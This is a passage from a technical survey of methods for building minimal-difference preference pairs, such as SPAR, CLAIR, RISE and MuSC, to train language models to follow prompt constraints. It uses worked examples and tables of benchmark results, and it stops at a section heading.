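Here $b$ is the number of refinements per response. For simplicity, this version checks them one at a time.

The table traces an invented search in which $b = 2$ and the actor answers the lantern prompt with a 96-word story that ends "They lived happily ever after."

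| Version | What the refiner changed | Words | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 96 | Fails: wrong ending |
| A | Added the required sentence after the old ending | 102 | Fails: too long |
| B | Replaced the old ending with "The devil is in the detail." | 97 | Fails: "detail" should be "details" |
| A1 | Started from A and cut the only sentence that mentions the lantern | 94 | Fails: no lantern |
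| A2 | Started from A and cut "They lived happily ever after." | 97 | Passes |

The search returns A2 and never refines B. In the resulting preference pair, A2 is the chosen response and the original is the rejected one. They differ only in the last sentence, so the rest of the story cancels out of the reward margin.

The search returns a version that passes, which may not be the one closest to the original. If A1 had cut a sentence about the wolf instead of the one about the lantern, it would have satisfied every constraint and been returned. The chosen response would then have lost part of the plot and kept "They lived happily ever after" just before the required sentence. Unneeded changes can also build up over several rewrites, because the final version is paired with the original, not with the version just before it.

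Cheng and colleagues also tried depth-first search, which follows one line of refinements down to the depth limit before starting another. In the example, it would check A1 and A2 before B.

### Training the actor and the refiner

A round yields about 5,000 refined pairs, or one for every two prompts. The actor trains on them once with DPO, using $\beta = 0.1$ and the small supervised loss described earlier. With 32 pairs per update, this takes roughly 160 updates.

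Each of the three rounds uses the current actor as its reference model, so DPO limits how far the actor moves within a round but not across all three.

The refiner trains by supervised learning on about 10,000 examples a round, about 4,000 of them refinements. In each refinement example, the input is the version just before the successful one, along with its judgment, and the target is the successful version. In the lantern search, the input would be A and the target would be A2. The original response would be the input only if a single rewrite had been enough.

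The remaining examples teach the refiner to judge responses. They come from the actor's responses and from versions produced during the search, each with a judgment that matches the majority. Passes and failures appear in similar numbers. A1 and A2 are useful examples because they are nearly the same story with opposite labels. Cheng and colleagues suggest that such examples make the refiner harder to fool, and removing tree search made it worse at judging responses designed to mislead.

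It is risky to let the refiner select which of its own outputs become training data. If it accepts a faulty rewrite, that rewrite becomes both a chosen response for the actor and a training target for the refiner.

### What the search costs

Cheng and colleagues limited each search to 15 nodes, where a node is one version of the response. A full tree with two refinements per response and three levels below the original has 15 nodes, but they don't say which branch and depth limits they used.

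Most searches ended well before the limit. The average search expanded about 3.7 nodes, and for Llama-3-8B-Instruct the average fell from 4.3 in the first round to 3.7 in the second and 3.4 in the third. The refiner was getting better at corrections, but the actor may also have been producing failures that were easier to fix.

If each node takes one rewrite and five judgments, an average search involves about 22 generations, most of them judgments, and 5,000 searches involve about 110,000. These counts don't include writing and judging the actor's initial responses. Cheng and colleagues ran the experiments on a machine with eight Nvidia A100 processors.

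### Why a single rewrite isn't enough

In slides for ICLR 2025, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, Cheng said that refinement keeps interfering factors out of the pair, while search makes the correction more likely to succeed.

To measure the second effect, Cheng and colleagues set aside 200 examples from the refiner's correction data and compared several ways of fixing the failed responses, with GPT-4o as the judge. All the methods except the single rewrite had the same computing budget.

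| Method | How it works | Successful corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | Writes one refinement, taking the most probable token at each step | 69.5% |
| Iterative refinement | Refines the latest version again and again | 71.0% |
| Best-of-N | Writes several refinements of the original and selects one | 74.0% |
| Breadth-first search | Explores several refinements at each level | 79.0% |
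| Depth-first search | Follows one line of refinements, then backs up | 79.0% |

The lantern example suggests why search might do better. Best-of-N always starts from the original, so it can't build on A, which has the right ending but too many words. Iterative refinement can build on A, but if its next version is A1, which has no lantern, it has to continue from there. Search can build on A and still try A2 when A1 fails.

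The 5-point advantage over best-of-N is uncertain because it amounts to only ten responses on this test. The advantage over a single rewrite is 19 responses, which is harder to attribute to chance.

Those extra corrections may be valuable out of proportion to their number. Without search, the pairs come mainly from failures that the refiner can fix in one attempt, such as a missing last sentence in a story well under its length limit. The harder failures, in which fixing one violation causes another, mostly drop out of the data.

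When Cheng and colleagues removed tree search from the pipeline, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's final strict IFEval score fell by 2.0 points for whole prompts and 0.8 for individual constraints. Its FollowBench score fell by 1.7. They suggest that the drop may come from a lack of difficult examples or from having fewer pairs. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since removing search changes both.

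The loss from removing search is also modest compared with the total improvement. The strict score for whole prompts rose from 70.6 to 78.0 with the full pipeline and would have reached 76.0 without search. Removing refinement altogether lowered the score slightly more, by 2.6 points. Training without successive rounds lowered it by only 0.9 points but lowered the FollowBench score by 2.0.

### Results on models from 2024

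The table gives the main results, with the average of the four IFEval scores and the soft satisfaction rate on FollowBench.

| Model | IFEval: original | After initial training | After three rounds | FollowBench: original | After initial training | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 65.8 | 75.5 | 60.4 | 62.9 | 64.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 77.9 | 78.0 | 81.8 | 63.5 | 66.8 | 68.8 |
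| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 74.2 | 74.7 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 69.5 | 72.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 83.4 | none | 86.1 | 70.8 | none | 74.3 |

Every model improved on both benchmarks, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct finished half a point above GPT-4-Turbo's 81.3 on IFEval. But refined pairs don't account for all of the smaller models' improvement. Mistral gained 18.0 points on IFEval, and 8.3 of them came from imitating GPT-4o-Mini before self-play began. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 5.3 points on FollowBench, 3.3 of them from the same imitation training. The 70B model had no initial training, so its gains of 2.7 and 3.5 points came entirely from self-play.

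Llama-3-8B-Instruct's IFEval average barely changed during initial training because its strict score for whole prompts rose from 70.6 to 73.4 while its loose score fell from 77.6 to 75.4. The model had probably learned to leave out remarks like "Here is your story", which count against a response only under the strict rule, but had become slightly worse at following the constraints. Self-play then raised the strict score by 4.6 points and the loose score by 4.5. Because both scores rose, this gain is more likely to reflect better constraint-following than the removal of such remarks.

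Cheng and colleagues also compared SPAR with other self-improvement methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using nearly the same number of training examples. Self-Rewarding, which has the model score separately generated responses and trains on the resulting pairs, reached 79.3 on IFEval. Meta-Rewarding, which also has the model assess its own judgments, reached 79.9. SELF, which uses refined responses but no rejected ones, reached 80.4, about the same as SPAR after one round. These methods also differ from SPAR in how they judge responses and what else they train, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pairs.

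The training did little harm to other abilities. Cheng and colleagues tested the models on GSM8k (school maths), TriviaQA (factual questions), MMLU (academic subjects) and HumanEval (programming). Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average rose from 67.6 to 69.2 and Mistral's from 51.6 to 57.8, but Mistral's MMLU score fell from 57.9 to 55.1 over the whole pipeline. Nearly all of the gain in the averages came from initial training. The three rounds of self-play changed the average by no more than 0.3 points for any of the four models.

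The same search can also improve a response before the user sees it. With search at inference, the trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 81.8 to 83.7 on IFEval and from 68.8 to 69.4 on FollowBench. Best-of-N generation, which produces several responses from scratch and selects one, improved faster at first as the number of generations grew, but search ended up ahead. Similarity between the failed and corrected versions is important in a training pair but doesn't matter here, because the user receives only the final version.

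These results are for models released in 2024, and newer ones fail IFEval much less often. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 87.2 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 before any further training, so this small model already scores higher than Llama-3-70B-Instruct after SPAR. But it averages only 33.6 on IFBench, so there are still many failures to refine when the constraints are less familiar.

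### Reruns and successors

In *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) reran SPAR's published code on two later models, using 12,000 training examples and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The scores below are the share of prompts where the model satisfied every constraint. Perturbed-IF is their own set of 200 prompts, each made by changing a constraint in an existing prompt.

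| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: original | After SPAR | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: original | After SPAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (108 prompts) | 71.2 | 72.2 | 80.6 | 79.9 |
| IFBench | 26.5 | 33.7 | 22.5 | 27.7 |
| Perturbed-IF | 42.5 | 42.0 | 49.0 | 52.0 |
| FollowBench | 50.9 | 29.6 | 51.5 | 43.7 |

Li and colleagues averaged these figures with the scores for individual constraints. The average fell from 52.8 to 49.9 for Qwen and rose from 55.3 to 55.7 for Llama.

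The gains on IFBench are encouraging, but the drop on FollowBench is worrying. Cheng and colleagues found improvements on that benchmark for every model they trained, whereas Qwen lost 21 points in the experiment by Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues attribute the weak results of earlier self-training methods on Qwen to the lack of supervision from a stronger model. If that is right, SPAR may depend more on its initial supervision from GPT-4o-Mini than one would expect from the name "self-play". Differences in models and training settings could also explain the drop. Li and colleagues were also testing SPAR as a competing method, so they had less reason to tune it than their own.

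Perturbed-IF comes closer than the other benchmarks to testing whether a model attends to constraints, because a model that has only learned familiar patterns should do worse when a constraint changes. SPAR raised Llama's score on it by 3 points but didn't change Qwen's. This is weak evidence either way, because the benchmark scores each changed prompt separately and doesn't check whether the model handled both the original and the changed version.

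Li and colleagues also used SPAR's training procedure with their own pairs. They changed a constraint in the prompt, sampled responses that satisfied one version of the prompt or both, and checked each constraint with code. Trained on pairs built from IFEval prompts, Qwen averaged 57.5 and Llama 59.3, well above the SPAR reruns. But besides changing how the pairs were made, they replaced the refiner's judgments with code, and a stronger model, DeepSeek v3.1, wrote both the new prompts and the code, so better checking could account for part of the difference.

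Another successor, *SEIF*, drops refined pairs altogether. Ren, He and colleagues (2026) object that the prompts in SPAR and similar methods don't get harder as the model improves. The number of nodes per search in SPAR fell over successive rounds, which fits that concern because it suggests that later rounds challenged the refiner less.

SEIF therefore trains a second model to write the prompts and rewards it when the first model violates their constraints. A filter removes prompts with contradictory constraints, because the second model could otherwise earn the reward easily by writing them. The first model then trains by reinforcement learning on several responses to each new prompt, and its reward is the share of constraints each response satisfies. Three rounds raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's loose prompt-level accuracy on IFEval from 73.9 to 78.6. When Ren and colleagues kept the difficulty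 of the prompts fixed, the model reached only 75.9.

Ren and colleagues also tested the Llama-3-8B model trained with SPAR. It scored 82.4 on the same IFEval measure but only 39.6 on Multi-IF, which uses three-turn conversations in eight languages. They did not report a score for the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the model may already have been weak on Multi-IF before SPAR. The IFEval score is also puzzling because it equals the one Cheng and colleagues reported with search at inference, whereas the model alone had scored 79.9.

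## Making pairs by revision, planted errors or omitted constraints

SPAR's search takes about 22 generations on average. Other methods produce the second response in a pair with one or a few generations, by revising a failed response once, planting an error in a good one, or leaving a constraint out of the prompt. The table shows each method applied to the prompt that requires a story to end with "The devil is in the details."

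| | Input | Operation | Output | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | A story with the wrong ending | A model rewrites the story once to fix the ending | Chosen: the rewrite. Rejected: the original. | The rewrite still has the wrong ending, or other parts of the story change too |
| Planted error | A story with the right ending | A model swaps the ending for a wrong one | Chosen: the original. Rejected: the damaged copy. | The edit doesn't violate the constraint, or it is a mistake the model never makes |
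| Omitted constraint | The prompt itself | A model answers the prompt with and without the constraint | Chosen: the answer to the full prompt. Rejected: the other answer. | The two stories differ throughout, or the second one satisfies the constraint anyway |

### Revision by a stronger model

To make the CLAIR pairs, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo lightly revise Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They told it to make the answers clearer, more correct and more engaging, so the pairs teach general quality rather than obedience to a constraint.

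In one example, a user shares a table of five restaurants and asks how relevant "A restaurant in Paris" is to it. Llama writes in one line that two of the restaurants are in Paris, but the table has three. The revision corrects the number, adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital, and drops Llama's closing question. A minimal-difference pair for a constraint would need an edit like the corrected number without the other two changes.

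To test whether the light revision mattered, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues made three more datasets from the same prompts. In the on-policy set, a judge picked the better of two Llama responses. In the off-policy set, both responses came from other models. In the Stronger Preferred set, the stronger model answered each prompt from scratch, and its answer was always chosen over Llama's.

The table gives the share of tokens the two responses have in common, the average number of single-character edits between them, and the largest gain at any checkpoint on the June and August 2024 versions of MixEval-Hard.

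| Dataset | Shared tokens | Edits | DPO, June | APO-zero, June | DPO, August | APO-zero, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 43% | 1,108 | 0.55 | 7.65 | 5.05 | 5.95 |
| On-policy judge | 39% | 1,258 | 4.00 | 4.65 | 5.20 | 5.35 |
| Off-policy judge | 18% | 1,203 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 4.30 | 4.65 |
| Stronger Preferred | 24% | 1,607 | −5.00 | −1.70 | −3.10 | −4.85 |

The most useful comparison is between CLAIR and Stronger Preferred, because in both, Llama wrote the rejected response and a stronger model wrote the chosen one. In CLAIR the stronger model revised Llama's answer, while in Stronger Preferred it wrote a new one. CLAIR scored 5.5 to 10.8 points higher in all four columns.

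CLAIR's advantage over on-policy pairs, which are two samples from the same model, is much less clear. CLAIR beat the on-policy set with APO-zero but lost to it with DPO on both versions of the benchmark. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judging model compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the best on-policy run gained 7.6 points and the best CLAIR run gained 5.1. Each MixEval-Hard figure is the best of 18 checkpoints, which favours runs whose scores vary more between checkpoints.

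CLAIR's pairs are only loosely minimal. The two responses in a pair differ by more than a thousand single-character edits on average, whereas swapping the ending of the story takes at most 30.

Revision also has a bias that independent sampling lacks. The reviser writes every chosen response and none of the rejected ones, so its tendencies all end up in the chosen responses, and adding more pairs won't average them out. Length may be one such tendency. After DPO on CLAIR, the model's AlpacaEval answers were 966 characters longer than before, compared with 341 after DPO on the on-policy set. With APO-zero, the increases were similar, at 520 and 484. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest telling the reviser not to lengthen the response. For a constraint pair, the reviser could likewise be told not to change anything outside the constraint.

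### Revision with a better answer in view

A reviser may not know what a good response would look like. In *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) used the better response in each ordinary pair as a guide. They had GPT-4 edit the worse response only where it fell short, and the edited version then replaced the better response as the chosen one. The full method, called BMC, also changes the loss.

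The edited pairs helped even with the ordinary DPO loss. Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 20.6% after training on the edited pairs and 16.0% with the originals. For Mistral-7B the figures were 18.6% and 15.1%. The unadjusted win rates hardly differed, so much of the benefit came from answers that were about as good but shorter, by about a quarter in Llama's case. Revised pairs can evidently make a model's answers either longer or shorter.

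The gain may also come from GPT-4's text, which replaced responses from models of varying quality. When Llama-3-70B-Instruct edited the responses instead, the full method scored 21.8%, compared with 22.4% with GPT-4. The gain therefore doesn't depend on GPT-4 specifically, but Llama-3-70B-Instruct was still much stronger than the model being trained.

Two further results suggest that similarity isn't enough by itself, and that what the two responses differ in matters at least as much. Jiang and colleagues sorted 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs into six groups by edit distance and trained a model on each group. The most similar pairs produced the lowest win rate, 7.7%. Editing those pairs raised it to 10.8%. In another test, they made rejected responses by having the starting model continue from the opening of the better response, so both responses began with the same words. The resulting model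 scored 15.2%, slightly below ordinary DPO.

Jiang and colleagues also tried the reverse, making the better response worse. Training on those pairs gave 18.9%, compared with 22.4% for pairs made by improving the worse response. They suggest that models trained to write well struggle to imitate natural mistakes. Scores from an embedding model, which measures similarity of meaning, support this explanation. The improved responses scored 0.88 for similarity to the real better ones, while the damaged responses scored 0.73 for similarity to the real worse ones.

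### When a model corrects itself

A developer without a stronger model might ask the model to correct its own failures, but training on those corrections can leave it worse than before. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *MuSC* as a baseline for their own method. Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated prompts, responded to them and corrected its responses, and was then trained on the resulting pairs. The share of constraints it satisfied on CFBench, a benchmark of constraint following, fell from 0.64 to 0.52. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.07% to 7.97%.

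The two scores were 0.60 and 6.20% with existing prompts instead of self-generated ones. Qwen2-7B-Instruct also got worse on both benchmarks. Huang and colleagues think the models couldn't correct their responses to complex prompts. If a correction still violates the constraint or damages something else, the pair is mislabeled and DPO teaches the model to prefer the flawed correction.

SPAR improved the same Llama model with refined pairs, but it used a trained refiner, majority votes and a search that returned only versions judged to pass. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) made self-correction work in mathematics with fewer resources. When two attempts at a problem both failed, they gave the model one of them with the right answer and asked it to find where the reasoning went wrong. A filter then removed the final answer from the correction and kept the correction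 only if the model could reach the right answer again from the remaining steps.

Training on pairs made by correcting failed attempts raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average on five maths tests from 17.9 to 22.2. The average reached only 18.0 when the model was given the right answer but not its failed attempt, and 21.0 without the filter. But plain DPO on two samples per problem reached 21.7, so corrections added little over ordinary pairs.

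Code could give similar help with constraints by reporting which one failed. For example, "The story has 107 words and the limit is 100" specifies what to fix, unlike a general request to improve the story.

### Errors planted in correct solutions

Adding an error to a good response should be easier than fixing a bad one. Xu and colleagues used this idea in RISE, their method for mathematical reasoning. The model samples five solutions to a problem, and RISE selects one that reaches the right answer and one that doesn't. The model then edits each step of the correct solution by replacing, swapping or deleting a few tokens. For example, it might change a number, substitute the wrong value or leave out a term.

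Each edited step is paired with the original step, and both follow the same earlier steps. Xu and colleagues discard pairs whose edit distance is too large. They train on one such pair per problem for Qwen2 and three for Llama-3.1, along with the ordinary pair of a correct and an incorrect full solution. They have the model plant the errors itself because, they argue, it can best identify the tokens where it is likely to make mistakes.

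Training on pairs with real errors and pairs with planted errors together raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's MATH score by nearly 8 points, to 59.9%. Either kind alone brought it to about 58%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 48.3% to about 50% with either kind and to 51.0% with both. The planted errors were therefore about as useful as real ones, and the two kinds of pairs taught the models partly different things.

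An analysis of the remaining mistakes supports this. GPT-4o classified the first error in each wrong solution, and a manual check found 46 of 50 classifications correct. Ordinary DPO didn't reduce the number of substitution errors or omitted terms, but RISE, which planted exactly those errors, reduced both. However, Qwen2's accuracy fell when Xu and colleagues used more than one edited pair per problem.

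### Planting a constraint violation

In a maths solution, changing almost any number makes the step wrong, so Xu and colleagues didn't verify that each edit had introduced an error. But most edits to a story leave its constraints satisfied. Cutting a sentence from a 90-word story doesn't violate a 100-word limit, and changing the wolf to a bear doesn't affect a required ending. So the editor has to target a particular constraint, and a checker has to confirm that the edit violated only that one.

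Even a targeted edit can fail to create a violation. *CompliBench* (2026), which tests how well judging models spot rule violations in dialogues, creates violations by rewriting a rule and having a simulated agent follow the rewritten version. A model may rewrite "provide at most 3 options" as "provide at only 2 options", but an agent that offers two options still satisfies the original rule. The benchmark therefore requires that no response could follow both versions.

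In *RecRM-Bench*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted violations in responses from a recommendation service on Meituan, a Chinese platform for local services. They selected 2,000 query-response pairs that met every requirement on a list covering areas such as format, process and style. A model then produced 6,422 faulty responses by rewriting the originals to violate one requirement at a time while keeping the rest intact. Real failures were concentrated in a few types, and planting violations let Zeng and colleagues create the rare ones. They used the results to train a reward model rather than for DPO, so the experiment doesn't show whether a language model would learn constraints from such pairs directly.

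Planting errors has two advantages for constraints. First, the chosen response is the model's own text, which a checker can verify before any editing begins. Second, the violation can be exact. Removing a required sentence breaks the constraint even if the model does it clumsily, which weakens the objection that models are bad at imitating natural mistakes. But the method needs at least one response that passes, so it can't start on a constraint that the model always violates. It also reverses the bias of revision, because the editor's habits appear in the rejected response instead of the chosen one.

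The planted violation should also resemble the model's own mistakes. If a model usually fails by adding a cheerful remark after the required sentence, training on pairs whose rejected response replaces that sentence will lower the probability of an ending the model rarely writes.

Mathematical errors also depend less on the prompt than constraint violations do. The step "7 × 8 = 54" is wrong under nearly any prompt, so a model should learn never to write it. "They lived happily ever after" is wrong only when the prompt asks for something else, so a model that learns never to write it has not learned to follow the constraint. The success of RISE is therefore good evidence that small planted differences can train a model, but weak evidence that they can teach it to consult the prompt.

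### Constraints left out of the prompt

MuSC changes the prompt instead of the response. The model splits a prompt into separate constraints, and the method drops about 30% of them at random but keeps the first because it usually defines the task. The model then turns the full list and the shortened list back into prompts and answers both. Its answer to the full prompt is the chosen response, and its answer to the shortened prompt is the rejected one. During training, both are treated as responses to the full prompt.

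Huang and colleagues used prompts with three to ten constraints, so a pair may involve one missing constraint or several. They discarded only pairs with two identical responses. None of the steps uses a stronger model.

The chosen response can also break a constraint that the reduced prompt omits, as it does in their own illustration. The full prompt asks for a four-line poem about a night scene, with five words per line and no reference to the moon or stars. The reduced prompt drops the number of lines and the ban on the moon and stars. The rejected poem has three lines and mentions stars, as intended. But the chosen poem begins "Moonlight glows on still lakes", which also violates the ban. It is still correctly labeled as the better poem because it has the right number of lines, but the pair doesn't help a model learn to avoid mentioning the moon.

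A model may also satisfy a constraint that nobody stated. Let $p$ be the probability that the answer to the full prompt satisfies the dropped constraint, and $q$ the probability that the answer to the reduced prompt satisfies it anyway. If the two answers are independent and only one constraint is missing, the pair has the right contrast with probability $p(1-q)$ and the reverse contrast with probability $q(1-p)$. Otherwise, both answers satisfy the constraint or both violate it. The values of $p$ and $q$ in this table are made up.

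| Dropped constraint | $p$ | $q$ | Right contrast | Reversed | No contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End with "The devil is in the details." | 0.9 | 0 | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Don't mention the moon | 0.9 | 0.7 | 27% | 7% | 66% |
| Use exactly 100 words | 0.2 | 0 | 20% | 0% | 80% |

Omission works best for a constraint that the model can satisfy but wouldn't satisfy by chance. For the other two constraints in the table, the two responses in most pairs wouldn't differ in whether they satisfied the constraint, but DPO would still train on their other differences.

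The two responses also differ in many other ways, because the model samples them independently and from different prompts. In one pair that Huang and colleagues print, the prompt asks for a sentence in the programming language C#. The chosen response is a short program, and the rejected one is an exclamation in plain English. In another, the prompt asks the model to find and correct the wrong word in a sentence, and the two responses pick different words.

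A checker can remove the mislabelled pairs, but not the differences in content. Li and colleagues, who also vary the prompt, check each constraint with a program, which they keep only if it runs and gets at least five of six test cases right. They count a response as satisfying a prompt only if it passes every program for that prompt, regardless of which prompt produced the response.

### Token weights from entropy

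MuSC tries to compensate for the differences in content by giving some tokens more weight in the loss than others. The weights come from entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. Let $x$ be the full prompt, $x^-$ the reduced one, and $v$ a token in the model's vocabulary:

$$
H_t(x) = -\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})
$$

$$
r_t = \min\!\left(2,\ \frac{H_t(x)}{H_t(x^-)}\right) \text{ in } y_w, \qquad
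r_t = \min\!\left(2,\ \frac{H_t(x^-)}{H_t(x)}\right) \text{ in } y_l
$$

The loss is DPO with each token's contribution multiplied by its weight, so the reward margin becomes $\sum_t r_t\,\delta_t(y_w) - \sum_t r_t\,\delta_t(y_l)$. The cap of 2 keeps extreme ratios from disrupting training. Huang and colleagues divide one entropy by the other, a step they call calibration, to remove uncertainty unrelated to the constraint, such as the many ways to begin a sentence.

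Suppose the model has written all of the story except the ending. With the full prompt, one next token is very likely, and the entropy is 0.3 nats. With the reduced prompt, many endings are possible, and the entropy is 3 nats. If this is the rejected story, the ratio is 10 and the next token gets the maximum weight of 2. If it is the chosen story, the next token gets a weight of 0.1.

Huang and colleagues explain the weights in terms of how well a token fits each prompt, but the entropy depends only on the text before the token. A large ratio marks a position where the constraint determines what should come next. The model is likely to have gone wrong there in the rejected story, so the extra weight makes sense.

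The small weight in the chosen story is more questionable because it makes DPO push the wrong ending down much harder than it pushes the right one up, which could encourage likelihood displacement. MuSC adds a small supervised loss on the chosen response, which works against this. The weights also depend on the constraint already affecting the model's predictions. If the required sentence has little effect on those predictions, the two entropies will be similar, and the weights will be close to 1 where the model most needs to improve.

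On a true minimal-difference pair, these weights would give a shared token one weight in the chosen story and the inverse weight in the rejected one, so the shared text would no longer cancel out of the margin. BMC mostly avoids this problem because it raises the weights of only the tokens that differ between the two responses. Each of those tokens gets a weight of 1 plus the inverse of its probability, up to a limit, and all the others keep a weight of 1.

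### Results and ablations for MuSC

The next table separates the effect of the pairs from that of the weights for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The CFBench columns give the share of constraints satisfied and the share of prompts with every constraint satisfied. In this version of the Self-Rewarding baseline, the model judges its own responses in more detail.

| Training | CFBench constraints | CFBench prompts | AlpacaEval 2 |
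|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.24 | 21.07 |
| *Self-generated prompts* | | | |
| Self-Rewarding, detailed judging | 0.68 | 0.28 | 19.03 |
| MuSC without token weights | 0.68 | 0.28 | 21.49 |
| MuSC | 0.70 | 0.32 | 23.87 |
| *2,000 existing prompts* | | | |
| Self-Rewarding, detailed judging | 0.68 | 0.29 | 20.98 |
| MuSC without token weights | 0.69 | 0.30 | 20.96 |
| MuSC | 0.69 | 0.30 | 23.74 |

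Without the weights, omitted-constraint pairs did about as well on CFBench as ordinary samples judged by the model itself. The weights improved CFBench results with self-generated prompts but made no difference with existing prompts. They helped most consistently on AlpacaEval 2, which measures general quality.

The full method did better on FollowBench, where the hard satisfaction rate rose from 62.4% to 66.7% with self-generated prompts, compared with 64.3% for the Self-Rewarding baseline. MuSC also improved Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, though the gain in satisfied constraints shrank from 10 points for the smallest model to 2 for the largest, which already satisfied 87% of constraints.

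Huang and colleagues also compared entropy with three other measures of confidence. On CFBench, the share of constraints satisfied was 0.71 with entropy and 0.69 or 0.70 with the others. The share of prompts whose constraints were all satisfied was 0.34 with entropy and between 0.29 and 0.32 with the others. They report a slightly larger drop, to 0.68 and 0.28, when they removed the calibration. But the five scores in that row of their table are identical to those for training without any weights on self-generated prompts, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.

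Two other ablations replaced the dropped constraint in the prompt, one with its opposite and the other with an unrelated constraint. Both did worse than omission. The share of constraints satisfied was 0.71 with omission and 0.68 with either replacement, and the AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 23.4 with omission to 18.9 with the opposite constraint. The opposite should nearly guarantee a violation, because a model told to mention the moon will probably do so, but Huang and colleagues found that the altered prompts produced responses too far from the chosen ones.

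If that explanation is right, making a violation more certain isn't worthwhile when it also adds interfering factors. Raising the share of dropped constraints from 10% to 50% had a similar drawback. CFBench scores rose and then slipped, while AlpacaEval 2 scores fell considerably.

### Plans made without constraints

*CARL* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied omission to planning tasks and removed all the constraints at once. Its DPO experiment used BlocksWorld, in which a model must rearrange stacks of blocks without breaking the rules for moving them. The chosen response was a correct plan for the full prompt. The rejected response was a random plan the model produced for the prompt without its constraints.

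Qwen3-8B solved 31.2% of the 500 test problems before training. Training on ordinary pairs of correct and incorrect plans raised this to 51.4%, and training on the same number of constraint-ablated pairs raised it to 53.8%, a difference of 12 problems. Performance rose with the number of pairs but declined at 3,200, which Qi and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in the plans, since they all came from one model.

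These pairs are nearly the opposite of minimal-difference pairs, because Qi and colleagues wanted the two plans to differ as much as possible. They also didn't check the rejected plans, some of which may have been correct, since, as they note, a model can produce a valid plan without seeing the constraints.

The small gain is weak evidence about whether the model attends to constraints, because the rules in BlocksWorld are the same for every problem. A model could learn them once and stop attending to them in the prompt.

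Their main method is more relevant to the question. It uses reinforcement learning without pairs and directly rewards the model for letting the constraints affect its output, as measured by the KL divergence between its output probabilities with and without the constraints in the prompt. The divergence would also grow if the constraints pushed the model toward a wrong plan, so the method needs a separate reward for valid plans.

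On TravelPlanner, where the constraints change from one request to the next, the extra reward raised the share of plans that met every requirement from 45.0% with the ordinary reward to 56.1%. On BlocksWorld, it raised accuracy from 73.8% to 77.2%. When Qi and colleagues hid the goal instead of the constraints, accuracy fell to 70.4%, so the benefit depended on which part of the prompt they removed.

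### The methods compared

The table includes SPAR for comparison. "Self-correction" is the baseline that Huang and colleagues tested.

| Method | Who writes the chosen response | Who writes the rejected response | What keeps the pair close | Stronger model needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | The refiner, by correcting a failure | The actor | A refiner trained on light edits | Yes, to prepare most of the models |
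| CLAIR | A stronger model, by revision | The model in training | Light revision of the same text | Yes |
| BMC | A stronger model, by editing the worse response | Whichever model wrote the worse response | Edits only where the response falls short | Yes |
| Self-correction | The model in training, by correcting itself | The model in training | A shared starting text | No |
| RISE | The model in training | The same model, by planting an error | About ten changed tokens and a limit on edit distance | No |
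| MuSC | The model in training, from the full prompt | The same model, from a reduced prompt | Similar prompts, but no shared text | No |
| CARL (DPO version) | The model in training, from the full prompt | The same model, from a prompt without constraints | Nothing | No |

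## Checking that a pair differs only in the constraint

A pair meant to differ only in the constraint may have the wrong label or differ in other ways too. Developers test the label with a *checker*, code or a judging model that assesses whether a response satisfies a constraint. To detect other differences, they need a measure of similarity.

Suppose a prompt asks why bread dough rises and adds three constraints: exactly two bullet points, the word "gluten", and fewer than 60 words. The model answers:

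- Yeast eats sugar in the dough and releases carbon dioxide.
- Stretchy protein strands trap the gas, so the dough swells.

This answer has two bullets and only 20 words, but it lacks the keyword. The table shows three attempts to repair it, and a pair that starts from a slightly different answer.

| Pair | Rejected response | Chosen response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | The answer above | "protein" becomes "gluten" | Only the keyword constraint changes |
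| Broken constraint | The answer above | Adds a third bullet, "Gluten makes the dough stretchy." | The keyword is there, but so is an extra bullet |
| Damaged sense | The answer above | "sugar" becomes "gluten" | All three constraints hold, but yeast doesn't feed on gluten |
| Wrong label | Second bullet begins "Gluten strands" | Second bullet begins "Stretchy gluten strands" | Both responses satisfy everything, but a checker that looks for lower-case "gluten" fails the rejected one |

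A checker that tests only the keyword would accept the pair with the extra bullet, and DPO would then train the model to prefer three bullets when the prompt asks for two. Counting satisfied constraints would also miss the difference, because each response satisfies two of the three. The pair's *constraint contrast*, which is how many more constraints the chosen response satisfies than the rejected one, is therefore zero, even though the responses differ on two constraints.

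Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, describe a worse case with six constraints, A to F. The chosen response satisfies A, B, C and D, and the rejected one satisfies D, E and F. The chosen response satisfies only one more constraint than the rejected one, but the two differ on five, and the pair trains the model against E and F. They fix this by reversing E and F in the prompt, so that the chosen response satisfies all six constraints. A simpler rule is to test every constraint on both responses and discard the pair if the chosen response does worse on any of them.

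### Code checkers

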